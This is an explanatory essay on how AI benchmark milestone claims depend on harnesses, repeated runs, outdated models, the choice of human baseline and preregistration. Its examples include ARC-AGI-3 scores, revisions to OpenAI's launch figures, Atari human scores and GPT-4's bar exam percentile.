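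A single success is not enough to support a milestone claim about reliability. A model that succeeds in 90% of attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once in eight, but it will succeed in all eight only 43% of the time.

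## The harness: is it the model or the software around it?

Repeating a test averages out luck, but every repetition goes through the same harness, the software that connects the model to the test. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. OpenAI put the higher figure in its launch announcement, and on the same day its president welcomed reporters to the "AGI era". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition, but it usually means AI that can do whatever people can.)

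### What the model gets to remember

A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next. To let it play a game, the harness sends it the current screen, receives a move, carries it out, and sends a new request. Each request has to contain everything the model needs to know about the game so far. If the harness leaves something out, the model has to work it out again or play without it.

Current models write private reasoning before they reply. A harness can send this reasoning back with the next request or drop it. If the harness drops it, the next request may include, for example, the fact that the model moved left on turn 12, but not that it did so to test whether a grey block was a wall.

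Long games also produce more text than a model can process at once. When the text reaches a limit, the harness can delete the oldest messages (truncation) or replace them with a summary (compaction). Truncation removes the model's record of how the first levels worked, which hurts its performance if later levels build on them.

Tools change what a model can do as well as what it remembers. A model that can run code can search a full log of the game for the last time it touched a certain object. It can also write a small simulation of the game and try a hundred plans in it before making a real move.

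### How ARC-AGI-3 keeps score

ARC-AGI-3 comes from ARC Prize, the foundation behind the coloured-grid puzzles that o3 solved in 2024. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 games played on a 64-by-64 grid. Players aren't told the rules or the goal and have to discover both by acting. Twenty-five of the games are public. ARC Prize uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test companies' models, and reserves the last 55 for a competition.

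The score depends on how many actions the model takes. If a human baseline needs *h* actions on level *l* and the model needs *a*, then, as *Schema* (2026) sets out the formula,

game score = Σ *l* · min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²) / Σ *l*,

where the upper sum covers the levels the model completed and the lower sum covers all of them. A second rule caps the score at the weighted share of levels completed, so a model that finishes four levels out of five gets at most 10/15, or 67%. The benchmark score is the average over games.

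Because the ratio of actions is squared, a model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets only 25% for that level. A score of 62.7% could therefore come from a model that finished every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or from one that got full marks on the levels it finished but got stuck on some late ones.

### From 0.4% to 38.3%

ARC Prize's standard harness gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. It carried the model's replies forward, so a model could leave itself notes, but discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. It also cut off the history at 175,000 characters. Each screen has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold only about 42 screens even at one character per cell. An efficient agent that NVIDIA built later needed an average of 265 actions per public game.

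When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43%. ARC Prize examined 160 replays in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and traced the failures to the models' reasoning. In one game, GPT-5.5 correctly identified a mirror effect but kept revising its guess about what kind of game it was playing. Its guesses included Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi.

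In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. This puzzled OpenAI, since the same model had completed Pokémon FireRed. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its researchers read the model's attempts and found that Sol had to interpret the game from scratch on every turn, because it could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. When they switched on retained reasoning and compaction, two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

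This casts some doubt on ARC Prize's earlier diagnosis. A model that keeps reopening a settled question may be confused, but it would do the same if its reasoning disappeared after every move. The harness can't have been the whole problem, though, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had just scored 30.2% on the standard harness, and Sol was still far from 100% with the new settings.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* made a bad comparison between Sol's new score of 38.3% and Opus 5's 30.2%. Sol's score came from the public games, while Opus 5's came from the semi-private ones, which are harder. If the two settings had raised Sol's semi-private score by the same proportion as its public score, it would have reached about 22%, below Opus 5's score.

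### Astra's two scores

By September, ARC Prize had a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which preserves a model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's results on the semi-private games with both harnesses.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness (nearest $100) | Cost, Provider Adapter (nearest $100) |
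|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The adapter scored higher and cost less than the standard harness at every setting. Changing the reasoning effort moved the score by 45 points on the standard harness but by only 3 points on the adapter. How much effort seems to matter for these games therefore depends on which of the two a tester uses.

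In the top row, the adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7% even though reasoning effort was set to "none", which should leave little reasoning to preserve. Most of that gain presumably comes from how the adapter handles the game's history.

Astra was a large improvement on Sol with or without the two settings, so the harness alone does not explain the result. Sol had used the same settings in July and reached 38.3%, on easier games. Replacing Sol with Astra therefore added at least 60 points with the settings on, and 55 points on the standard harness.

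### How people used the result

*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the launch briefing with the words quoted in its title. According to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026), he left it to users to decide whether Astra was AGI, but added "I think we're there". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report from The New Stack in which Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

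This milestone claim has no threshold, because OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans, which does not specify a benchmark score. Fried's account of the briefing does not mention ARC-AGI-3. Other journalists linked the claim to that benchmark, and The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes OpenAI as declaring the AGI era "on the strength of a 99.9% score".

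A widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%. It appears in the results table of OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, where OpenAI explains in a footnote that Astra ran on OpenAI's own harness with two changed settings. Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness. OpenAI had published a score for Sol with the two changed settings five weeks earlier, but the table does not include it. The Next Web admitted that its launch coverage had repeated the comparison without the caveat, and gave 62.7% against 7.8% as the fair version.

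ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but refused to call it AGI. It had warned at the benchmark's launch that a near-perfect score would not be proof of AGI, because the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals. It also wrote that a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 on the standard harness, which Astra had not done.

ARC Prize's finding that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels also comes from runs with the adapter. Anyone who repeats "human parity" without naming the harness omits the same detail as the headlines about 99.9%.

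### Launch figures that changed afterwards

The day after the launch, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's post for Fortune. OpenAI had put it online shortly after 2 p.m., withdrawn it, and republished it that afternoon with different numbers. Some have since gone back to their first values:

| Figure in the launch post | First version | Republished version | Later version |
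|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, recent software exploits | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |

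OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluation scores vary by a few points depending on the exact model version, the harness and the run, and that it had made fixes so the numbers were its best estimates. It said the 11.5% reflected a reasoning level that customers could not buy. OpenAI first said it had withdrawn the post because of a bug in its publishing software, then because of an internet outage. It then said it could not disclose the reason, but that the benchmark figures were unrelated.

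The changes to the mathematics scores temporarily made Astra's lead look much bigger. All the published percentages on that test fit a set of 41 problems, so Fable's drop from 87.8% to 78% would mean four fewer problems solved. Forlini notes that OpenAI usually takes rivals' scores from published leaderboards. If it did so here, noise between its own runs cannot explain the change, and OpenAI must have switched sources.

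The evidence for deliberate manipulation is weak. Raising Sol's exploit score made Astra's improvement look smaller, and the corrections on HealthBench Professional, a medical test, favoured Anthropic. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy suspected "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions to get a higher score. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI thought late changes were normal, and wanted companies to state what had changed whenever they revise a score.

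Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.9% in the published post. The first is ARC Prize's figure for max effort and the second is its figure for high effort. According to the post, OpenAI reports the best score at any effort level, so it was probably just applying that rule. Picking the best of six results is a mild form of selection after the fact, but here it added only 1.3 points.

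### The case for each harness

OpenAI defends the adapter by arguing that people normally use its models with their earlier reasoning preserved. The models are trained that way, ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding product Codex both keep the reasoning, and any developer can turn on the same settings. A test that discards it measures the models in a setup few people would choose. Such a test also makes for an odd comparison with people, who remember their plans from one move to the next.

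François Chollet, who designed ARC-AGI-3, largely accepted this. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He allowed general settings that weren't developed for the benchmark and are available to every customer. He saw "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but thought it acceptable if they clearly report the settings and the cost.

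ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a common basis for comparing models. It gives every model the same interface and information, and each model must choose which notes to keep. With the adapter, the tester cannot see part of what passes between requests, so outsiders cannot tell how much the provider's software contributes.

Identical conditions do not affect all models equally, however. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives standard-harness scores for three later models, and the right-hand column below shows the higher scores that ARC Prize lists for them:

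| Model | Standard harness | Listed score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Faisal confirms that the GPT-6.2 and Gemini scores on the right used a provider adapter, and Fable's presumably did too. With the standard harness, Fable scores 16 points lower and Gemini 48 points lower. Fable leads with the standard harness but GPT-6.2 leads with the adapters, so a claim to have the best model on ARC-AGI-3 is incomplete unless it names the harness.

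The adapter is the better basis for a claim about what customers can get. The standard harness measures a narrower ability, which is how well a model performs when it has to write down everything it needs to remember. That ability may matter for AGI, but a low score doesn't show that the model can't learn an unfamiliar game.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains both harnesses, and the foundation has promised to label each result. The leaderboard's summary table still lists GPT-6 at 99.95% and GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in the same column.

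The boundary between model and harness also changes over time. The *ARC-AGI-3* report points out that step-by-step reasoning began as a prompting technique that outside researchers wrapped around a model, and that OpenAI later built it into o1. Once a company puts a technique behind its own interface, testers count it as part of the model.

### Harnesses built around the puzzles

The adapter contains no information about ARC-AGI-3. At the other extreme, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves, and it would get the same score with any model or no model. Harnesses between these extremes are harder to judge.

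The *ARC-AGI-3* report argues against custom harnesses using the example of one built by researchers at Duke University, which lets a model run code to search its own history. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one public game, TR87, but in another, BP35, the score was 0% with or without it. ARC Prize concludes that gains on games a harness's builders have seen do not carry over to games they haven't.

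The example is better read as evidence that the harness transfers unevenly. According to the report, the harness's builders had worked with three other games, LS20, FT09 and VC33, and had no access to the rest of the public set. TR87 and BP35 were therefore equally new to them, yet the harness worked on one and failed on the other. The result also shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grid and choose sensible moves, which its 0% score had obscured.

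Later harnesses did far better. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from the open-source toolkit Strands Agents, reports a score of 99.95% using Claude Opus 5 and compares it to the 30.16% that ARC Prize had measured for the same model. NVIDIA reached 100% with Opus 5 and AVO, a system it had first used to speed up software for its chips.

Both results come from the public games. NVIDIA says so and warns that the difference from ARC Prize's 30% does not measure what AVO contributed. Strands Agents does not name the set but mentions 25 games, and only the public set has 25. ARC Prize's 30.16% is a semi-private score, so both results differ from it in the games used as well as the harness. ARC Prize never reports public scores on its official leaderboard, because the public games are easier and a harness's designers may have studied them.

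Strands Agents also describes its harness as the minimal one that developers use every day, but it incorporates PRO-LONG, a research harness whose team had tested ARC-AGI-3 for ARC Prize at an early stage. NVIDIA took parts of its game interface from VISTA, another system for playing ARC-AGI-3. Both harnesses do have general-purpose parts, but both teams had help from people who knew the games.

GPT-5.6 Sol allows a cleaner comparison, because all its scores here come from the same public games. It scored 13.3% on the standard harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) then reported 95.35% with Schema, a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens, and use it to plan moves. Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below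 80 at a higher reasoning effort and kept the better score. That inflates the result, but it is unlikely to explain most of a 57-point gain.

Schema's builders had little choice of games, since ARC Prize does not release the other two sets for general academic use. ARC Prize would have to run such a harness itself to find out whether it works on unseen games. The 2026 competition, which uses the private games, provides some encouraging evidence. Faisal reports that the winning system, from the company Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, though specialised training may have contributed as much to that score as the harness did.

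### Milestones that a weak test conceals

The main defence of a favourable harness is elicitation, which means bringing out the best performance a model is capable of. On this view, the harness reveals an ability the model already had. The Provider Adapter fits that description well, because it adds no information about the games and the gain appeared on games OpenAI had not seen, but the replay harness does not fit it at all.

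If a model passes a test with a general-purpose set-up, it has the ability under that set-up. A failure proves less, because the model might still pass with another set-up. In March, ARC Prize reported that frontier AI scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. This was accurate for the standard harness, but the Duke team had already solved the benchmark's three preview games in about as many actions as people needed.

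Limited testing time can have the same effect. ARC Prize had only a short window to test Opus 5, so it ran the model only at high effort (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026). On the same harness, Astra scored 54.8% at high effort and 62.7% at max, so Opus 5's 30.2% may also be too low.

OpenAI's July investigation was also selective checking. Its researchers looked for faults in the harness because the score was surprisingly low, and they might not have looked if it had been surprisingly high. They did find a real fault, and ARC Prize's later tests of a different model on hidden games confirmed that the fault mattered.

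### Old models in new papers

A paper can also understate what AI can do by testing a model when better ones already exist. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how common this is. They searched a large index of academic work for papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026 and found 112,303 candidates. Of these, 18,574 tested named models on tasks in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning.

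The study measured each paper's distance from the frontier using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number and sets GPT-5 at 150. The gap is the score of the best model publicly available at the time minus the score of the best model the paper tested. Among the 12,668 papers that could be scored, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later, larger Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

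The size of the gap depends heavily on test dates, which only 18.4% of the papers with full text available reported. Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the rest. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scorable model, the median gap was 3.52 points. Papers that give dates may also be more careful in other ways, or the estimated dates may be too late, which would make the frontier look further ahead than it was. Both figures show a lag, but 10.45 is probably not safe to quote alone.

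The findings on reporting don't depend on those estimates. About 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts disclosed whether it was on. Changing the reasoning setting moved Astra's score on the standard harness by up to 45 points.

Gringras and Salahshoor preregistered their plan and listed their departures from it, including a switch to a cheaper language model for reading the papers. They could not afford to have people check the full collection, and compared several models' readings on a sample of 150.

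They also illustrate how small handicaps might add up. If nine features of a test each reduce a model's performance by 10%, and the losses multiply, the model keeps 0.9⁹, or 39%, of its performance. They acknowledge that the features may not be independent, and Astra's results show that they can be strongly dependent. Turning reasoning down lowered performance substantially on the standard harness but barely on the adapter, so no single figure for the loss would be right.

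The audit does not establish that any paper's conclusion was wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor stress that a paper can test a model far behind the frontier and still reach a true conclusion, and they did not rerun any tests with newer models. Even the best models may fail at some tasks. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist covering details such as the exact model, the test date, the reasoning mode, the tools and the harness. With those details, a reader could see that "AI fails at clinical diagnosis" meant that GPT-4o mini failed with its tools and web search switched off.

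## Choosing the human comparison

A claim that AI has reached "human level" needs a human comparison, and choosing it can matter as much as choosing an up-to-date model to test. Researchers have to decide which people to include, under what conditions they take the test, and which statistic summarizes their results. Google's claim for Gemini Ultra, for instance, depended on an estimate that human experts would score 89.8%. Researchers can make these choices after they know the system's score.

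### Three human scores for one game

When OpenAI introduced Random Network Distillation (RND), it announced that RND exceeded average human performance on Montezuma's Revenge, which OpenAI put at about 4,700 points. Lehman and colleagues compared Go-Explore with two much higher human scores, the expert average of 34,900 and the world record of 1,219,200. RND's average of 11,347 points is more than twice the average person's score, about a third of the experts' and less than 1% of the record.

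When Lehman and colleagues changed the human comparison, they also changed the statistic. They compared Go-Explore's average with the experts' average, but its highest score with the world record, and concluded that it met "even the strictest definition" of superhuman performance. Its average at the time was 38% of the record. Comparing highest scores makes some sense because a record is itself a highest score, but it describes the agent's best game rather than its usual play.

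The usual scale for comparing results across Atari games, with random play at 0% and a human reference at 100%, is the human-normalised score. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives the formula:

human-normalised score = 100 × (agent's score − random play) / (human score − random play).

Descriptions of the human reference score for Atari games vary widely. Google Research attributes it to a professional games tester, and OpenAI calls it the average human score. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) call it a beginner's score.

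The human reference score also depends on the test conditions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) lists a human score of 4,182 for Montezuma's Revenge under "human starts", where each game begins from a position taken from a person's play.

Even a single player's scores can give researchers several human baselines to choose from. For *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017), a person played each of 42 Atari games between three and twelve times, and an agent learned from the recordings. The agent beat the player's worst attempt on 29 games but the player's best attempt on only 14.

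### Means, medians and world records

An agent's average across games can be far above human level while it loses to people on most of them. Here are five games from the tables in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, with the scores of its tuned agent:

| Game | Random play | Human | Agent | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.6 | 27.9 | 368.9 | 1,397% |
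| Bank Heist | 21.7 | 644.5 | 886.0 | 139% |
| Battle Zone | 3,560 | 33,030 | 24,740 | 72% |
| Alien | 128.3 | 6,371.3 | 1,033.4 | 14% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 25 | 4,182 | 42 | 0.4% |

The mean of the five scores is 324% and the median is 72%. Breakout accounts for most of the mean. The median is less sensitive to one extreme game, but it would stay at 72% even if the agent scored nothing on Alien and Montezuma's Revenge.

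Toromanoff and colleagues compared Atari scores with human world records, which they found for 58 games, instead of the usual human reference. On the usual scale, the records had a median of about 4,400% and a mean of 99,300%. Rainbow, then the leading general Atari agent, had a median of about 200% and a mean of 800%, so it was superhuman by the usual standard but far below the best human players.

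"Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?" set the human world record for each game at 100% and tested its own improved agent, Rainbow-IQN. With no practical time limit, the agent's median score was 3.13% and its mean was 30.89%, and it beat the record on 4 of the 58 games. It beat one record with 30 minutes per game and none with five minutes. People had set many of the records over several hours of play, so a short limit would have made the comparison unfair to the agent.

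World records are a demanding standard because they are the best results of the keenest players, whereas Toromanoff and colleagues averaged their agent's scores over 100 consecutive games. An agent that falls short of a record may still play as well as a good amateur. But their results do refute any suggestion that Rainbow had surpassed the best human players on Atari.

Later agents beat the usual human reference on all 57 games in the standard set, and their developers called this superhuman. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) disputes this, partly because of record human scores and partly because the agents learn slowly. It argues that a superhuman agent should also learn more efficiently than people. Rainbow-IQN trained on 200 million frames per game, or more than 900 hours of play.

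### GPT-4 and the bar exam

In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Multiple-choice questions and essays each account for half of the exam's 400 points. GPT-4's reported score was 298, and most of those states require 270. GPT-4 is long out of date, and the dispute that followed doesn't show how current models would do.

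Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found no explanation of the percentile in OpenAI's technical report. The exam's organisers do not publish percentiles. One possible source is a chart from a recent exam, mentioned in a footnote to a draft paper by the researchers who ran the simulated exam. Illinois used to publish such charts for its own, similar exam, and its February 2019 chart puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

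Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and repeat candidates score much lower. The same GPT-4 score looks less impressive against other groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers | About 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July test takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
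| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The first two rows come from the Illinois charts. Martínez had to estimate the others because detailed scores for those groups are not public. He assumed that first-time scores follow a bell curve, doubled the published multiple-choice average to get a mean of 287.6, and inferred the spread from New York's pass rate. On that curve, about 62% of first-time candidates score below GPT-4 and about 31% score below the pass mark. Leaving out everyone who failed gives

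(62 − 31) / (100 − 31) ≈ 45%.

GPT-4 therefore drops 17 percentile points with the same answers. The paper's abstract gives 48th instead of 45th, which is the figure in its tables for a score of 300.

The objection to the February group is strong, because most readers would take "test takers" to mean an ordinary set of candidates. The figures in the lower two rows are less certain, since they depend on assumptions about the curve. Even the July figure dates from before Illinois adopted the Uniform Bar Exam.

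The essay scores are also uncertain because the lawyers who graded GPT-4's essays had neither the official marking guide nor examiner training. They compared the essays with sample answers, and initially knew which answers were GPT-4's. Martínez calculates that if their scores were nine points too high, GPT-4's essay percentile among July candidates would fall from 48th to 31st.

He got 75.6% correct on the multiple-choice section, close to the original 75.7%. A bare prompt lowered the score to 70.9%, and a prompt with worked examples raised it to 79.5%. Those two scores fall at the 70th and 95th percentiles among July candidates. On this half of the exam, the prompt mattered more than whether GPT-4 was compared with July candidates or only with people who passed.

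VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers reject Martínez's lower percentile. Their main claim was that GPT-4 passed the bar exam, and he accepts that it did unless the essay grades were wildly wrong. July candidates are the natural comparison for a claim about test takers. A claim about lawyers should compare GPT-4 with people who passed, although they had little professional reason to aim for more than a pass.

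### The human baseline in ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize describes its ARC-AGI-3 games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people finished each game, usually out of about ten who tried. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that testers tried 414 candidate games, of which 135 made it into the benchmark, and that developers reworked games that too few people could finish. Games therefore had to be solvable by humans to be included, and the 100% is not a typical person's success rate.

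ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that testers made 342 attempts at the 25 public games and finished the game in 145 of them (42%). All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35.

ARC Prize sets the baseline for an AI's efficiency using only people who succeeded. According to its *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. If an even number of people completed the level, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle values.

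Suppose ten people try a level. Four complete it, in 20, 30, 50 and 90 actions, and six give up. The baseline is 50 actions. An AI that needs 60 scores (50/60)², or 69%, and appears to be below human level. But it did better than seven of the ten people, because one needed more actions and six never finished. If the six were counted as needing unlimited actions, the median person would not have completed the level.

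This effect is largest on hard levels, where more people drop out. A game's later levels are usually the hardest, and they also count most toward the score.

OpenAI used the public gameplay logs to estimate that the average human tester scored 48%. This is consistent with the solvability claim, because testers who got stuck earned nothing for unfinished levels and lowered the average, even though someone else finished every game.

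Whether an AI is above human level can therefore depend on which figure its developers use. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes an agent that cleared 143 of the 183 levels in the public games and scored 59.4%. That beats OpenAI's estimate for the average tester but is well short of 100%, the score for finishing every level as efficiently as the baseline. The paper calls the agent's efficiency "super-human" on the games it worked out, because its median level took 23% fewer actions than the baseline. This median also leaves out failures, in this case the agent's. The agent matched or beat the baseline on 66% of the levels it cleared, or only about half of all 183.

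Leaving out people who failed makes the AI look worse, while leaving out the AI's failures makes it look better, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel. The choice of human comparison hardly matters for GPT-6 Astra, because its score of 99.9% with the Provider Adapter is far above the average tester's and almost full marks.

ARC Prize also changed the baseline after it had seen many results. It originally used the second-best person on each level, but found that one lucky early choice could set a standard that others had no fair chance of matching. It switched to the median and reported that scores rose by only about half a point. The effect on a single level can be much larger. If the second-best person took 40 actions and the median person took 60, an AI that took 50 would score 64% under the old rule and get full marks under the new one. ARC Prize had a good reason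 for the change and published it, but a claim of human parity made under one rule may not hold under the other.

### What to settle before the test

A fair comparison needs a claim about a specific group, such as average adults or practising lawyers, and a sample that represents it. The plan should also state who will be excluded. ARC Prize dropped sessions in which people rushed through the games with little effort. This is sensible, but it raises the human average if most of the dropped sessions were failures. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded 64 paid volunteers thinking aloud as they played the public games, and their data set contains 144 successful runs. It is useful for studying how people work out the rules, but it can't show how often people fail. Its action counts would also make a poor baseline, because participants were asked to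 prioritise detailed commentary over finishing quickly.

Pay and time limits affect how hard people try. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that testers received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they solved. They had about 20 minutes per game, but the median failed attempt lasted only 5.9 minutes. With a larger bonus, more of them might have persisted and finished, so the 42% and 48% figures may understate what people can do.

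ARC-AGI-3's rules don't penalize thinking, so an AI that can run code may use it to simulate its plans, while people have to plan in their heads. ARC Prize points out that its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. For a fair comparison, researchers would either give people similar tools or limit the claim to the combination of model and tools.

The comparison also needs a rule about prior practice. ARC Prize counts only a person's first attempt at a game. It left data from an earlier public preview out of its baselines because some players might have tried the games anonymously before logging in. For an AI, the equivalent of practice is training on the test's games or on close imitations of them.

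People and AI systems should also be scored with the same formula, with failures counted for both. On ARC-AGI-3's public games, every AI score would then appear next to the average tester's 48%. The median score of successful players could still appear beside it, labeled as such.

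## Preregistration: fixing the choices in advance

A company may choose the human comparison, the harness and the number of runs before a test, but readers can't know that it did unless it leaves a record. In preregistration, researchers publish a time-stamped record of their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before they know the results. Psychologists often use the websites AsPredicted and OSF Registries for this, and medical researchers use registries such as ClinicalTrials.gov.

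### Exploring and confirming

Preregistration separates exploratory work, in which researchers look for patterns and may change their methods as often as they like, from confirmatory work, in which they make a prediction and fix the method before collecting the data that will test it. In confirmatory work, the choices (φ in Gelman and Loken's notation) can't depend on the data (*y*), because the data don't exist when the choices are made.

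Take the team whose model scored 73% on an exam with a pass mark of 75%, then 76% after someone raised the length limit. If the team had preregistered the test, its confirmatory result would be 73%, and the 76% would be exploratory. The team could still register a new plan with the higher limit and test the model on new questions, and a pass on those would be confirmatory.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) accepts departures from a preregistered plan if researchers disclose and justify them.

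### Heart trials before and after 2000

Medicine provides striking evidence for preregistration. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had registered its outcomes in advance, while all 25 published from 2000 on had. Seventeen of the earlier trials (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only 2 of the later ones (8%).

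Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. Without a registered main outcome, the investigators could have presented that measure as the main result. The success rate would then have been close to that of the earlier trials, at between 48% and 56%, depending on how many of the two trials that succeeded on their registered main outcome were also among the twelve.

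But registration was not the only change around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin found little support for some rival explanations. The later trials were no more likely to compare a drug with an effective alternative instead of a placebo. They could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, which would leave less room for a new treatment to help. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin say their study cannot show that registration caused the drop.

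In their tables, ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as blood pressure, weight or the state of an artery, which are usually easier to change than death rates. Only four of the later trials had a main outcome of that kind. This difference may explain part of the drop but not all of it, because among trials that counted deaths or events such as heart attacks, successes still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

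The evidence from psychology is mixed. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier comparisons in which preregistered studies had a lower share of positive results than other studies, 64% against 79% in one and 48% against 66% in the other. Both comparisons included some studies that a journal had reviewed before the data existed, so preregistration alone may not explain the gap. When the paper compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered, the preregistered ones had larger samples but no lower share of positive results. Vaccaro cites this paper as a sign that the reforms are working, which overstates its findings.

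### Plans that researchers did not follow

A plan constrains researchers only if someone compares it with the paper. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) checked 27 preregistered studies, published in *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017, against their plans. Two had followed their plans. Of the other 25, one disclosed every departure and nine disclosed none.

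Van den Akker and other colleagues found similar problems in *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* (2023), which compared 459 preregistrations with the resulting articles. About half of the studies left out at least one registered hypothesis, and more than half added a new one.

Some registrations also come too late. *An observational study on the adherence to study registrations* sampled 376 registered German studies, most of them medical, and found that only 56% had been registered in advance. Kaplan and Irvin found the same problem among the older trials in their sample, many of which were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov after their results were published.

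Even leading advocates of preregistration have failed to do it properly. In *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (2023), Protzko and colleagues reported that 86% of attempts to replicate 16 new findings had succeeded, and credited practices including preregistration. One co-author was Leif Nelson, who helped coin the term "researcher degrees of freedom". *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024. Protzko and colleagues had stated that the analysis behind the title was preregistered, but it was not, although the individual experiments were. The journal also found that they had chosen outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data.

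Those are all failures to preregister properly, but Szollosi and colleagues object to preregistration itself in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020). They argue that a good theory already determines what to predict and how to test it, so a plan adds little. If the theory is weak, the plan just records an arbitrary guess, and researchers learn little even if the guess is right.

The objection also applies to AI. Preregistration would not have made OpenAI's 2025 olympiad result better evidence of new mathematical ability, because a plan can't make a test measure the right thing. It can help answer the narrower question of whether a system met the stated threshold under the stated conditions, which is often what disputes about milestones are about.

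### A Turing test with and without a persona

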